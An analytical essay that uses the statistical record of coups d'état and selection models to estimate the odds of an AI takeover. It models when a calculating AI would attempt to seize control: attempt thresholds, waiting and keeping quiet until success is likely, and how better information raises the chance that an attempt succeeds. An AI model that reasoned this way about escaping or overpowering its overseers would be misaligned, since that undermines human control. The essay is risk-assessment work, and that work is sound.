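# What the success rate of coups implies for the odds of AI takeover, once plotters' choice of moment is taken into account

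## Separate the rates that the argument runs together

A coup d'état is an open, illegal attempt by soldiers or other insiders of a state to remove the people who govern it. Political scientists keep lists of these attempts, and on the usual counts about half of them succeed. People also use this figure in arguments about AI takeover, in which an AI system, or several acting together, gains control over human affairs that humans cannot take back. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so any estimate of its odds has to draw on something else, and coups are an obvious choice. A plotter in a barracks and an AI on a company's servers both start with access that outsiders lack, and both do better if nobody suspects them until they act. *AI-enabled coups*, an essay about small groups of people who might use AI to seize a state, argues that its threat models "largely translate like-for-like" to AI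 takeover. But that claim is about methods, and it gives no reason to think that the success rate carries over too.

Some people find the coup record reassuring. Colonels have tanks and know which garrisons will follow them, and they still lose about half the time. An AI that starts without a single soldier should expect poor odds, and a sensible one would leave the idea alone. The opposing view is that an AI would not gamble the way a colonel does. It would calculate, keep quiet and move only when it was nearly sure to win, so the first attempt that anybody noticed would probably be the last one needed. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the blunt version: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, and a warning shot is a failure or a lesser disaster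 that alerts people in time.)

The two camps misunderstand each other because "the odds of takeover" can mean several different quantities. The coup lists give the share of actual attempts that succeed. The reassured camp treats this share as the chance an AI would have whenever it happened to try. The other camp infers that an AI would take over from the claim that its attempts would succeed. This does not follow, since an agent that waits for near-certainty may never try.

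### The selection argument

Plotters do not draw their dates from a hat. They wait until the president is abroad or the army has gone unpaid, and then they go. This makes the coup figure a product of a selection effect, a distortion that arises when whatever picks out the observed cases also bears on how they turn out. Spelled out in steps, with "winnable moment" for a time at which an attempt would succeed, the argument runs:

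1. About half of recorded coup attempts succeed.
2. Plotters choose when to attempt, and they go ahead when the odds look good to them.
3. Their judgement is worth something: the moments they choose are winnable more often than the moments they let pass.
4. So an attempt at a time picked by chance would succeed less than half the time.
5. An AI would also choose its moment, and would choose better than human plotters do.
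6. So an AI's attempts would succeed more than half the time.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If plotters' hunches were worthless, the moments they chose would be no better than the rest, and the one-half success rate would also apply to a random moment. Given premise 3, step 4 follows by arithmetic, because the average over all moments includes both the better moments plotters chose and the worse ones they skipped.

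Steps 4 and 6 can both be true, which causes a lot of confusion. Readers who stop at step 4 conclude that the success rate of coups overstates an AI's chances, while those who continue to step 6 conclude that it understates them.

"Choose better" in premise 5 can mean two things. An AI might have better openings, because it is more capable or sees more, so the moments at which it moves are more winnable. Or it might set stricter conditions and turn down a chance that a colonel would have taken. Step 6 follows on either reading, but the two readings have opposite effects on the chance that a takeover happens. Better openings raise it, because the AI can win more often without making fewer attempts, while stricter conditions lower it, because the AI makes fewer attempts and passes up some that it would have won.

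Both readings appear among people who expect an AI to be nearly certain to win. *If Anyone Builds It* relies on better openings. It claims that once a rogue superintelligence exists as an opponent, humanity has essentially lost. If that is right, the AI could win at almost any moment, and patience would hardly matter. Others expect the AI to wait until victory is assured. Such an AI would pass up chances that are merely decent, and *Can the AI afford to wait?* questions whether it would get a later one.

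### Four rates and one identity

Four quantities need separate names.

- The random-moment rate is the chance of success if an agent attempted at a time picked by chance. Anyone who corrects the coup figure for selection is trying to recover this number.
- The success rate given an attempt is the share of actual attempts that succeed. This is the coup researchers' half.
- The unconditional odds are the chance, over a stated period, that an agent makes an attempt and succeeds.
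- The agent's own estimate is the chance of success that the would-be attacker assigns, on the information it has at that moment.

The word "unconditional" can mislead, because people use it both for the random-moment rate and for the chance that a takeover happens at all. The first use is understandable, since correcting for timing removes the condition that the plotter picked the moment. But the random-moment rate still assumes that an attempt takes place. In a country whose officers never attempt a coup, the random-moment rate might be 20%, but the unconditional odds of a coup would be zero.

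A simple identity connects the two quantities that matter most for forecasting:

unconditional odds = chance of an attempt × success rate given an attempt

This equation follows from the definition of conditional probability. It holds for any period in which an agent makes at most one attempt, provided both factors on the right refer to the same agent and period.

*Power-seeking AI and existential risk* summarizes a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that uses a longer chain of the same kind. Carlsmith split the route to an existential catastrophe from AI into steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get roughly 5% by 2070. A year later he raised that to more than 10%. Both figures are overall chances, so they cannot contradict a success rate of a half. An overall 5% could mean a 10% chance of an attempt that succeeds half the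 time, or a 50% chance of an attempt that succeeds one time in ten.

The same mix-up can happen with coups alone. A forecaster who writes as efosong on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site gave 48% to a coup question covering the six months from late September 2024, and agreed with other commenters on a base rate of about 40 to 50%. These figures are chances of a successful coup within six months, though they resemble the familiar finding that about half of coup attempts succeed. They can be calculated from how often coups succeed in a given period, without counting the failures. For a three-month question, the figure would have been a good deal lower even though the plotters were just as competent.

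### What counts as an attempt

For the comparison with coups, an attempt is an overt move to seize control. A wish, plan or plot does not count without such a move. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) uses a stricter definition, under which an AI is trying to take over only if it actively chooses a plan, partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover. Carlsmith also assumes that the choice is rational from the AI's perspective, which requires the AI to see at least a realistic chance of success, and that the AI's estimate of that chance is decently calibrated. An estimator is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

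Carlsmith offers these as simplifications that he could relax, and they are reasonable, but they introduce a selection effect. Coup researchers count reckless attempts along with careful ones, while Carlsmith's definition excludes the reckless ones. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) complains that writers on existential risk almost always concentrate on a near-flawless AI and treat the mediocre or buggy ones that come before it as unimportant. If some of those earlier systems try to seize control too soon, their failures would lower the success rate for overt moves of every kind but not the rate for rational attempts, which would therefore be higher. An AI's success rate is comparable with the coup figure only if both include reckless attempts or both exclude them.

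Carlsmith also points out that an AI may start by seeking somewhat more freedom or resources and aim at takeover only later, whereas human rebellions are more often all or nothing. So it may be harder to say when an AI's takeover attempt began than when a coup attempt did.

### The attempt threshold

A rational agent does not need good odds in any absolute sense. It needs odds good enough for the stakes. Call the agent's own estimate p. Set the value of not attempting at zero, let B be the gain from success and C the loss from failure, both measured against not attempting. An attempt is then worth, on average,

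p × B − (1 − p) × C

to the agent. It prefers the attempt when this is above zero, that is, when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Collect the terms in p and the condition becomes

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the attempt threshold. The agent prefers to attempt if its chance of success is above the threshold, and is indifferent if the two are equal. If B is 3 and C is 2, the threshold is 2/5, or 40%. If the gain and the loss are equal, it is 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, it is 90%. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so the choice of units has no effect. The formula assumes that both are positive. An agent that would gain nothing by winning has no reason to attempt at any odds.

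Because B and C are measured against not attempting, they depend on what the plotter would have without an attempt. Carlsmith's framework has the same ingredients, though he does not combine them into a formula. They are how much the AI values the world after a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how much it dislikes a failed attempt, how likely it thinks success is, and how much it values its "best benign alternative", the best plan that involves no takeover. In a later essay, from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith applies these to an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. She puts her chances at about 50-50. Success means about $10 million and a life on the run under another identity, while failure could mean anything from a hack that fails unnoticed to the police coming to her door. At even odds,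 the attempt is worthwhile to her only if B is larger than C. B is what the money is worth to a fugitive, minus her distaste for lying and stealing, and minus the value of the job and ordinary life she would give up. Liking her job makes B smaller and C larger, because she has more to lose either way.

If an agent values a failed attempt at 0 and a successful one at 1, the chance of success it needs before it will try equals the value it places on not trying. An AI that values the status quo at 0.75 on this scale therefore needs a 75% chance of success before it attempts a takeover.

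All of this assumes that the agent maximises expected value. Carlsmith makes this assumption for convenience. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also builds his formal analysis on it, but he calls it substantive and doubts the argument that any sufficiently optimised agent must behave this way. An AI with a flat prohibition on seizing power would have no threshold, because it would not try at any odds of success.

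Whether takeover would be worthwhile for an AI is disputed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider the objection that the expected costs of disempowering humanity may exceed the benefits. They reply that the benefits would seem very high, and that for a sufficiently superior AI takeover should be easy "and thus not costly". This reply conflates the chance of success, p, with the loss from defeat, C. Ease raises p, which is how the AI clears the threshold, and it may also reduce the resources the attempt takes. But it doesn't make defeat any less bad for the AI, so C and the threshold can be as high as ever. At a 99% chance of success, the gain has to exceed only one ninety-ninth of the loss for the attempt to be worthwhile. At 50% it has to exceed the whole loss, and at 20% four times the loss.

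So the reply works for an AI that is that superior, but quickly becomes less convincing for weaker ones. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes "easy" power-seeking, where the AI can basically ignore the downside of failure, from the "non-easy" kind, where it cannot. He thinks the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the easy kind. Tarsney's formal analysis reaches a compatible result. Power is useful for a very wide range of goals, and knowing this helps more in predicting what an agent will do if the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

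### A hundred moments

An example with small numbers puts the four rates side by side. The numbers are illustrations and do not estimate any real risk.

Suppose a plotter could strike at any of 100 moments, 20 of which are winnable, but cannot tell which. Its general reading of the situation signals "go" at 80% of the winnable moments and 20% of the others. Its attempt threshold is a 40% chance of success.

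| | Winnable | Not winnable | All moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| No "go" | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 32 moments with a "go", 16 are winnable, so a calibrated plotter estimates its chances at 50%. That is above its 40% threshold, so it attempts. Of the 68 moments without a "go", 4 are winnable, about 6%, so it makes no attempt. Over all 100 moments, the plotter makes 32 attempts and succeeds in 16. The random-moment success rate is 20%, the success rate given an attempt is 50%, and the unconditional odds of success are 16% per moment, which is the 32% chance of an attempt times the 50% success rate.

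The agent's own estimate of its chance of success is 50% at some moments and 6% at others. The average of these estimates over the attempts equals the success rate given an attempt, and the average over all 100 moments equals the random-moment rate of 20%. A calibrated agent can report very different numbers at different moments and be right each time.

The random-moment rate and the unconditional odds are easy to confuse in this case because they are close, at 20% and 16%. The 4-point gap is the share of moments when the plotter would have won but didn't try. The two figures differ more over a longer period. Suppose the plotter meets ten such moments in a row, each independent of the last, and can make only one attempt. The chance of at least one "go" is about 98%, so the unconditional odds over the whole period are about 49%, while the random-moment rate is still 20%.

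A plotter that succeeds in half its attempts may be willing to act on worse than even odds. If it is calibrated, it acts only when its estimated chance of success is at or above its threshold, so its success rate is the average of those estimates and will exceed the threshold unless every attempt was a borderline case. In the example, the threshold is 40% and the success rate is 50%, but a threshold of 10% or 45% would have produced the same 32 attempts and 16 successes. An observer can infer from the record that the threshold is no higher than 50%, but little else about it. Even that inference fails if the plotter is overconfident, because it may require a 70% chance, believe it has one, and succeed half the time.

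The threshold governs the marginal attempt, the least promising one that the agent is still willing to make. Suppose the signal is a little finer, so that the 32 "go" readings divide into 10 strong ones, of which 7 are winnable, and 22 weak ones, of which 9 are. The plotter's chances are then 70% after a strong reading and 41% after a weak one. With a threshold of 40%, it acts on both and still wins 16 times in 32, but most of its attempts had only a 41% chance. This plotter acts on worse than even odds, which weakens the reassured camp's argument that a failure rate of a half gives an AI reason to hold back. Whether even odds deter a plotter depends on the stakes.

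The finer signal also lets us put numbers on the two possibilities in premise 5. Under stricter conditions, the threshold rises to 60% and everything else stays the same, so the plotter acts only on strong readings. With better openings, the threshold stays at 40%, but 40 of the 100 moments are winnable instead of 20, and "go" readings keep the same 80% and 20% rates.

| | Winnable moments | Attempts | Successes | Success rate given an attempt | Unconditional odds per moment |
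|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base example | 20 | 32 | 16 | 50% | 16% |
| Better openings | 40 | 44 | 32 | 73% | 32% |
| Stricter conditions | 20 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 7% |

The last two plotters have similar success rates, both well above the coup figure, as step 6 predicts. But one is twice as likely as the base plotter to end up in power, while the other is less than half as likely, because it passes up nine attempts that would have succeeded to avoid thirteen that would have failed.

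## Estimate how much of the coup success rate comes from choosing the moment

In the hundred-moment example, we know which of the moments the plotter let pass were winnable. Coup researchers don't know this, because a coup that nobody tried has no outcome. They have to infer it from the attempts they see, and what they can infer depends on what they count.

### Fix the denominator

The best-known source for the one-half figure is a 2011 dataset by Powell and Thyne. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* counts 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. An attempt counts as a success if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev is therefore classed as a failure, because the plotters held power for only three days.

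Powell and Thyne count a coup as a success if the plotters hold power for a week, a threshold they concede is somewhat arbitrary. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, require a month. Both thresholds are lenient compared with the definition of AI takeover, which requires control that humans cannot take back. Powell and Thyne's data count a junta that falls on its tenth day as a success, so the share of attempts that win lasting control must be lower than a half.

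The measured success rate also depends on who counts as a perpetrator. Some earlier lists include only coups by soldiers. Powell and Thyne also include coups by civilians in government, because civilians sometimes start a coup and the army decides later whether to back it. Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia attempted a coup in 1962, but he could not win support throughout the military, and he failed. A list limited to soldiers would leave out cases like his and would probably overstate the success rate.

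The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, casts a wider net. Its version 2.2.2 lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. A third count puts coups against the background of all the years in which one might have happened. Zhu (2024), in *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts*, takes an updated version of the Kentucky list, with 491 attempts and 245 successes since 1950, and sets it against 11,365 country-years. (A country-year is one country observed for one year.)

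| What the successes are divided by | Successes | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (Powell and Thyne) | 227 | 457 | 49.7% |
| Attempts (Cline Center) | 472 | 880 | 54% |
| Attempts and known conspiracies (Cline Center) | 472 | 1,161 | 41% |
| Country-years (Zhu) | 245 | 11,365 | 2% |

The gap between 49.7% and 54% comes from coding rules and dates. One recent update by the Cline Center added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had considered and rejected. The Cline Center also counts self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers the constitution denies him, while Powell and Thyne exclude them. Self-coups probably succeed more often than other coups because the leader already holds office. Even within Powell and Thyne's data, the success rate varies by region and period. It ranges from 33% in Europe, on only 12 attempts, to 56% in Asia, and 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010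 succeeded.

The 2% in the last row is the chance that a randomly chosen country-year contains a successful coup. (A looser count of over 12,000 country-years gives about the same figure.) It is an instance of the unconditional odds: attempts in roughly 4% of country-years, times a success rate of a half. It is not the random-moment rate, because in the other 96% of country-years nobody tried, and nobody knows how often an attempt would have worked. Call that unknown success rate q. Then

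random-moment rate = 4% × 50% + 96% × q = 2% + 0.96q

The random-moment rate is 2% if every untried coup would have failed, and 50% if untried coups would have succeeded as often as the real ones. If plotters pick better moments than the ones they skip, the rate is somewhere between the two. The hard part is estimating q, the share of untried coups that would have succeeded.

### Plots that left no trace, and plots that never existed

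Conspiracies might help show how many coups were considered but never attempted, but Powell and Thyne exclude them, along with rumours. Large news outlets often ignore such stories, and governments have reasons to invent them. A ruler can claim to have foiled a plot in order to justify taking emergency powers or jailing a rival. In October 2000 the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged conspiracy, and it is unclear whether they would ever have acted. Among the events that earlier researchers had listed as coups, Powell and Thyne found 167 with no overt challenge to the executive, most of them plots and rumours.

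Marshall and Marshall do list plots, but they consider their coverage of them more questionable than their list of successful coups, which they are confident is complete, and their coverage of failed attempts, which they call good. If some failed attempts also go unreported, the true success rate is lower than the published one. It would be 47% if Powell and Thyne had missed one failure in ten, and about 43% if they had missed one in four.

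The selection argument is about plotters who consider a moment and decide against it, but those cases are missing from every list. A colonel who sounds out two friends, dislikes their answers and drops the idea has every reason never to mention it. Known conspiracies are a poor substitute, because in many of them the security services caught the plotters before they had a moment to turn down. The 41% therefore isn't even a rough estimate of the success rate at a random moment, since it reflects both the judgement of plotters and the vigilance of governments, and includes an unknown number of invented plots.

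### Plotters also choose where and how

Some countries are much worse places to attempt a coup than others. In Zhu's table, Venezuela has 13 attempts and no successes, while Haiti has 13 attempts and 9 successes. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, a country with 13 attempts would have at least 9 successes about 13% of the time, so Haiti's record is unremarkable. Thirteen failures would occur only once in 8,192 times. Venezuela's record is a little less surprising because I picked the most extreme country in the table, but it is still hard to attribute to chance alone. Its plotters either faced an unusually secure state or judged their chances unusually badly.

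Coup plotters also choose their method. People who want to remove a leader can instead start a rebellion, hire an assassin or seek help from a foreign army. Powell (2012) reports in his doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict*, that coups account for 70% of the 489 irregular exits of leaders between 1875 and 2005. Civil wars removed fewer than one-seventh as many leaders as coups did. These figures count removals, not attempts, so they can't be used to tell which method is most likely to succeed. But an officer tends to launch a coup when he has troops near the capital, and one without a regiment joins the rebels or stays at home. The one-half success rate therefore describes people who had picked a suitable method as well as a suitable moment. Correcting for timing does not remove the advantage of choosing the method.

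### How a selection model recovers the missing cases

Economists have the same problem with wages. They observe what people with jobs earn and want to know what people without jobs would earn, but people decide whether to work partly based on the wage they could get. James Heckman developed the standard method for handling this in the 1970s, and it can also be applied to coups.

1. An attempt equation gives each country-year a score. Part of the score comes from things researchers can measure, such as regime type or military spending, and the rest is a hidden term, u, for everything they can't. An attempt takes place if the score is above zero.
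2. An outcome equation gives the same country-year a score for how winnable a coup would be, with a hidden term of its own, v. If an attempt takes place, it succeeds when this score is above zero.
3. The two hidden terms may be correlated. Researchers usually assume that both follow a bell curve and write the correlation as ρ (rho).
4. A computer searches for the weights, and the value of ρ, that make the actual mix of quiet years, failures and successes most probable.
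5. The researcher then applies the outcome equation to every country-year, including the quiet ones. The average is the random-moment rate.

The correlation, ρ, measures how well plotters pick their moments. Suppose the commander of the tank regiment next to the palace has privately promised to keep his men in barracks. No dataset records the promise, but it makes an attempt more likely, which raises u, and makes success more likely, which raises v. If plotters often act on facts of this kind, ρ is positive. If they act for reasons that have little to do with whether they can win, such as anger or the imminent loss of their commands, ρ is close to zero. It could even be negative if plotters mostly strike when they are cornered and their position is bad.

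We can estimate this without seeing the outcome of any untried coup if we find a factor that changes how often people attempt coups but has no effect of its own on whether they succeed. Suppose such a factor doubles the number of attempts. The additional attempts must come from moments that plotters would otherwise have skipped. If these succeed less often than the usual attempts, plotters had been skipping bad moments, and ρ is positive. If they succeed just as often, choosing the moment had not raised the success rate. Without such a factor, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption about the bell curve, for which there is no particular evidence.

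### What the coup studies found

Powell describes his dissertation as the first study of coups to use a selection model. He fitted the model to yearly data on 151 states from 1962 to 2008, using a version in which both equations predict a yes-or-no outcome. He wanted to know whether coup-proofing, the steps leaders take to stop their own armies from removing them, works. Leaders can buy the army's goodwill with pay and equipment. They can also use what Powell calls structural coup-proofing, which makes a coup harder to organise, for instance through a presidential guard or several ground forces that distrust one another.

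Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of military spending per soldier lowered the yearly chance of a coup attempt from 3.3% to 1.9%. Attempts were also less likely to succeed where spending was higher. Structural coup-proofing had no detectable effect on the number of attempts but greatly reduced their success rate. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in the number of ground-combat forces cut the success rate from 77% to 22%. The same move on an index of the number and size of armed counterweights cut it from 69% to 36%.

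This counts against the idea that plotters judge their chances well. They would know about a rival force across town, and if it cuts the odds of success by more than two thirds, a careful plotter should wait for a better opening. There would then be fewer attempts, and those that went ahead would succeed about as often as before. Powell instead found as many attempts as ever, with more of them failing.

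This finding is tentative, because the effects on success are significant only at the 10% level and the main model's outcome equation has 231 cases, against 5,002 for the attempt equation. Counterweights may also deter coups even though the model didn't detect it. Earlier research cited by Powell found that leaders who fear a coup are the most likely to build counterweights, so these may be most common where the risk of a coup is highest, which could hide a deterrent effect. Powell's journal article of the same year, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, uses data up to 2000 and concludes that both kinds of coup-proofing deter coup activity.

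Powell's tables give the weights in the two equations but not the correlation between their hidden terms, so the correction can't be calculated directly from them. Zhu fitted a double probit, the same pair of yes-or-no equations, to data that include the 491 attempts. He estimated the correlation at 0.709, which is large, and positive as the selection argument predicts. But the p-value was 0.445, meaning that if the true correlation were zero, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about 44% of the time.

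This estimate is too imprecise to show whether selection is weaker than Zhu had expected, though he reads it as a hint that it may be. If the p-value comes from the usual test, the standard error is about 0.93, and a 95% interval around 0.709 runs from below −1 to above 1. A correlation must lie between −1 and 1, so the interval rules out no possible value.

The reason is probably the factor meant to separate the two equations. Zhu uses the number of previous coups, which he assumes affects attempts but not success. In his results it had no clear effect on attempts, so it does little to separate them. Past coups probably affect success too, since officers in a country with a long history of coups have had practice. Powell's tables list the same variables in both equations, which doesn't solve the problem.

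### From the correlation to a random-moment rate

We can still work out what each possible correlation would imply. Suppose plotters attempt coups in 4% of country-years and half the attempts succeed, and we leave out the measured factors so that only the hidden terms u and v matter. In the moments plotters choose, u is then on average 2.15 standard deviations above its mean. If the correlation is 0.3, v is on average 0.3 × 2.15, or about 0.65, standard deviations above its mean in those moments. Since half the attempts succeed, success must require v to be at least about 0.65 standard deviations above its mean. That is true of 26% of all moments, so an attempt at a random moment would succeed 26% of the time.

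| Correlation (ρ) | Random-moment rate | Success rate had anyone tried in the quiet years (q) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 74% | 75% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 13% |
| 0.709 | 6% | 5% |
| 1 | 2% | 0% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates from any dataset. Zhu's full model does not imply 6%, because it also contains measured factors. But the figures show how sensitive the correction is. Someone who takes Zhu's 0.709 at face value would say that timing accounts for nearly the whole success rate, while someone who sets it to zero because it is not significant would say that timing accounts for none of it.

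Another problem with the 4% is that a random country-year may well fall in a state where no officer has considered a coup for generations. Powell and Thyne found attempts in only 94 states. The corrections in the table therefore cover the choice of place as well as the choice of moment, and only the choice of moment has a clear counterpart for an AI that is already on a particular company's servers. The fairer comparison is with a plotter who is already in position and picks a date.

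Military regimes come nearer to that, because they are full of people in a position to attempt a coup. By Zhu's count, they had 110 attempts in 638 country-years, or 17%, and 48% of the attempts succeeded. By the same arithmetic, a correlation of 0.3 gives a random-moment rate of about 31%, and 0.709 gives about 14%. The correction is smaller because plotters used one moment in six, and those moments can't all have been exceptional.

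### Do plotters pick well?

The correlation can't be pinned down directly, so we have to use other evidence. Plotters do not act at random. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) ran over three million regressions on monthly data for 164 countries to see which of 66 proposed causes of coups hold up regardless of what else is in the model. They found that slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence held up best, and they suggest that unrest and a weak economy help plotters to coordinate and to believe that they can win.

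It is unclear whether plotters improve their odds by waiting for a bad economy. In Zhu's model, better economic conditions reduce both attempts and success, as we would expect if plotters timed their attempts well. In Powell's model, neither income nor growth has much effect on attempts once he accounts for spending per soldier. In the few versions of his model where growth does seem to affect success, coups launched in an expanding economy do better.

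Zhu reports that attempt rates range from 2.3% of country-years in democracies to 17.2% under military rule, while success rates range only from 44% to 56% across types of regime. He concludes that the similarity in success rates "cannot be due to chance" and must come from plotters selecting themselves. In his account, fewer people try where coups are difficult, and those who do try have found an opening as good as plotters find elsewhere.

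That would produce the pattern, but so would plotters not choosing their moment. If every attempt has an even chance of success no matter when it is made, success rates will be about the same everywhere, however many attempts there are. The six groups in his table differ no more than would be expected by chance if they all shared a single success rate (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.73).

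Strong selection seems inconsistent with his table. Suppose moments were equally winnable in all regimes, the correlation ρ were 0.709, and the threshold for success were the same as in the 4% example. Plotters in democracies, who use only the best 2.3% of moments, should then succeed about 58% of the time. Plotters under military rule, who use the best 17.2%, should succeed about 27% of the time. The observed rates are 52% and 48%. Military regimes had 110 attempts, so the 21-point gap between their predicted and observed rates is far too large to be chance. If ρ were 0.3, the predicted rates would be 53% and 42%, which are consistent with the data.

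Strong selection could still fit the evidence, because military regimes may be easier to overthrow by just enough to cancel the difference. Zhu does think they are less stable, because the officers who share power distrust one another, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly. Powell's plotters also apparently attempted coups despite counterweights they could see. Together, these points favour the weaker correlations in the table. A correlation between 0.1 and 0.5 would put the success rate of coups at random moments between about 40% and 15%. That range is a judgement, and the existing data cannot rule out a rate of 5%.

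### An average of a half does not reveal a threshold of a half

Zhu also starts from the comparison of gains and losses that gives the attempt threshold. Both are hard to measure, so he treats them as equal, which makes the threshold 50%. He then hypothesises that plotters probably require at least a 50% chance of success, and the observed success rate of 49.9% appears to support this.

The 50% threshold comes from assuming equal stakes, not from coup data. Gassebner and colleagues use nearly the same formula but compare the expected payoff of a coup with the status quo, without assuming equal stakes. Repressive regimes punish failed plotters with exile, torture or execution, so plotters there need better odds to justify an attempt. An officer whose budget has just been eliminated has less to lose by trying. On this account, the threshold varies by country and year.

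If plotters judged their chances accurately and acted only when those chances were at least 50%, they would succeed more than half the time, unless every attempt was a borderline case. With chances spread evenly between 50% and 100%, they would succeed 75% of the time. The observed average is a half, and the margin of error for 491 attempts is about four points either way, which is far too small to explain a gap of 25 points.

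So either many plotters accept worse than even odds, or they think their odds are better than they are. Zhu partly concedes this, noting that the average need not match what plotters believed beforehand, and that plotters who are irrational or strike in self-defence may not care much about the odds. Given these exceptions, the data no longer support 50% over 30%.

### Other reasons for an even split

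If plotters' judgement is as unreliable as this suggests, the success rate may instead be near a half because coups are hard for everyone involved to predict. The political scientist Naunihal Singh has argued that a coup is a coordination game within the military. Most officers want above all to be on the winning side and to avoid a civil war, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The outcome then depends on their expectations, which can shift within hours.

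In *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago accept this model of a coup but think Singh goes too far in giving popular support no role. They point to Burkina Faso, where the presidential guard seized power in September 2015. Protests broke out, and within four days leaders of the regular army announced that their troops were marching on the capital to restore the government. They also quote the Brazilian general Golbery do Couto e Silva, who was involved in several coup attempts in the 1960s. He said that activists for or against a government are always a minority, and that they "wait until a consensus has developed" because they do not want to risk bloodshed or a split in the army.

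The general's remark supports selection, since plotters do wait for the mood to turn, but the coordination account limits how well selection can work. Plotters most need to know what hundreds of other officers will do on the day. They can't ask them all, and many of those officers don't know themselves. In the model, v is large and plotters see little of it, so ρ is small and the random-moment rate stays fairly close to the observed one. Coordination does not explain why the split should be even, because a game in which everyone guesses what everyone else will do could favour the incumbent four times out of five.

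Overconfidence is a plausible alternative, given how conspiracies recruit. Plotters talk mainly to people they expect to agree with them, and anyone with serious doubts has good reason to keep quiet or stay away. Even without this, optimists are more likely to act. Suppose ten groups of officers look at the same government, which a coup would topple 30% of the time, and their guesses range from 10% to 60%. The groups that guessed high will act, and they will still win only 30% of the time. They acted because they overestimated their chances, and the moments they chose were no better than any others. Overconfidence therefore shrinks the correction too. It is also consistent with the Venezuelan case, which is hard to reconcile with the other explanations. But it is hard to test, because without a record of what plotters believed beforehand, any success rate is compatible with some degree of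 overconfidence.

The last explanation comes from the study of lawsuits. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that plaintiffs should win about half of the cases that reach trial, almost regardless of how many disputes they deserve to win. Both sides estimate how a court would rule, and when the answer is obvious, they settle to save legal fees. The cases left for trial are the close ones, which split about evenly if both sides estimate fairly well and have similar amounts at stake.

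In the case of coups, plotters with no chance give up, and plotters who can't be stopped get what they want without firing a shot. Something like the second case happened in 1959, when the Argentine military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet but left him in office. Powell and Thyne do not count that as a coup attempt. If such bargains kept most of the lopsided cases out of the data, we could learn almost nothing from the near-even success rate about the odds at a random moment. The record would look the same whether 5% or 60% of random moments were winnable.

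The theory would also explain why success rates are so similar across regimes. But conspirators, unlike litigants, can't show the other side their evidence, because a colonel who proves to the president that he has the tanks also exposes himself to arrest. Armies can bargain openly as institutions, as the Argentine one did, but a small group of plotters has to decide alone and in secret, so the government's estimate of the odds can't help weed out the obvious cases. The theory also has trouble with Venezuela, where plotters who were clearly going to lose tried anyway.

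## Replace the human plotter's information with an AI's

Conspirators have to guess what hundreds of officers will do on the day of the coup, and the coup record suggests that they often guess badly. An AI working inside a ministry or an army might know much more, because it could read more messages than any conspirator and compare the situation with every coup on record. Better information would not necessarily raise either the share of the AI's attempts that succeed or the odds that it takes over.

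To isolate the effect of information, this section keeps everything else the same, including the share of winnable moments and the 40% attempt threshold. In reality, the threshold would change too. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), for instance, models an AI whose overseers may shut it down at any step, which changes what it can expect from holding back. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

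### A signal that is right 95% of the time

In the hundred-moment example, 20 moments were winnable, and the plotter judged correctly 80% of the time whether a moment was winnable. The plotter made 32 attempts and won 16. Now suppose the plotter judges correctly 95% of the time.

| | Winnable | Not winnable | All moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go" | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| No "go" | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

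The plotter makes 23 attempts and wins 19 of them. Its success rate per attempt rises from 50% to 83%, but the chance of a successful coup at any given moment rises only from 16% to 19%. The plotter benefits mostly by avoiding defeats, which fall from 16 to 4, while victories rise by only three. Someone who saw only the attempts would think the plotter had become far more dangerous.

Even a perfect signal would produce only 20 successes, because only 20 moments are winnable. Information can find these moments but cannot make more of them, so it cannot raise the unconditional odds per moment above the random-moment rate of 20%. A plotter with no judgement at all, who attempted at every moment, would also win 20 times in 100. It would lose the other 80. Perfect information spares the plotter those 80 defeats and adds no victories. (The ceiling applies to each moment separately, so an agent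 that can wait through many moments has more chances to find a winnable one.)

| Signal is right | Attempts | Successes | Success rate given an attempt | Unconditional odds per moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | none to measure | 0% |
| 75% | 35 | 15 | 43% | 15% |
| 80% | 32 | 16 | 50% | 16% |
| 95% | 23 | 19 | 83% | 19% |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20% |

The odds change most near the top of the table. If the signal is right less than about 73% of the time, even a "go" leaves the chance of success below 40%, so the plotter never acts. Once the signal is slightly more accurate, the unconditional odds jump from zero to almost 15%. Improving it from there to perfect foresight adds less than six points. So in this example, whether an AI's judgement is good enough to act on matters much more than whether it is superhuman.

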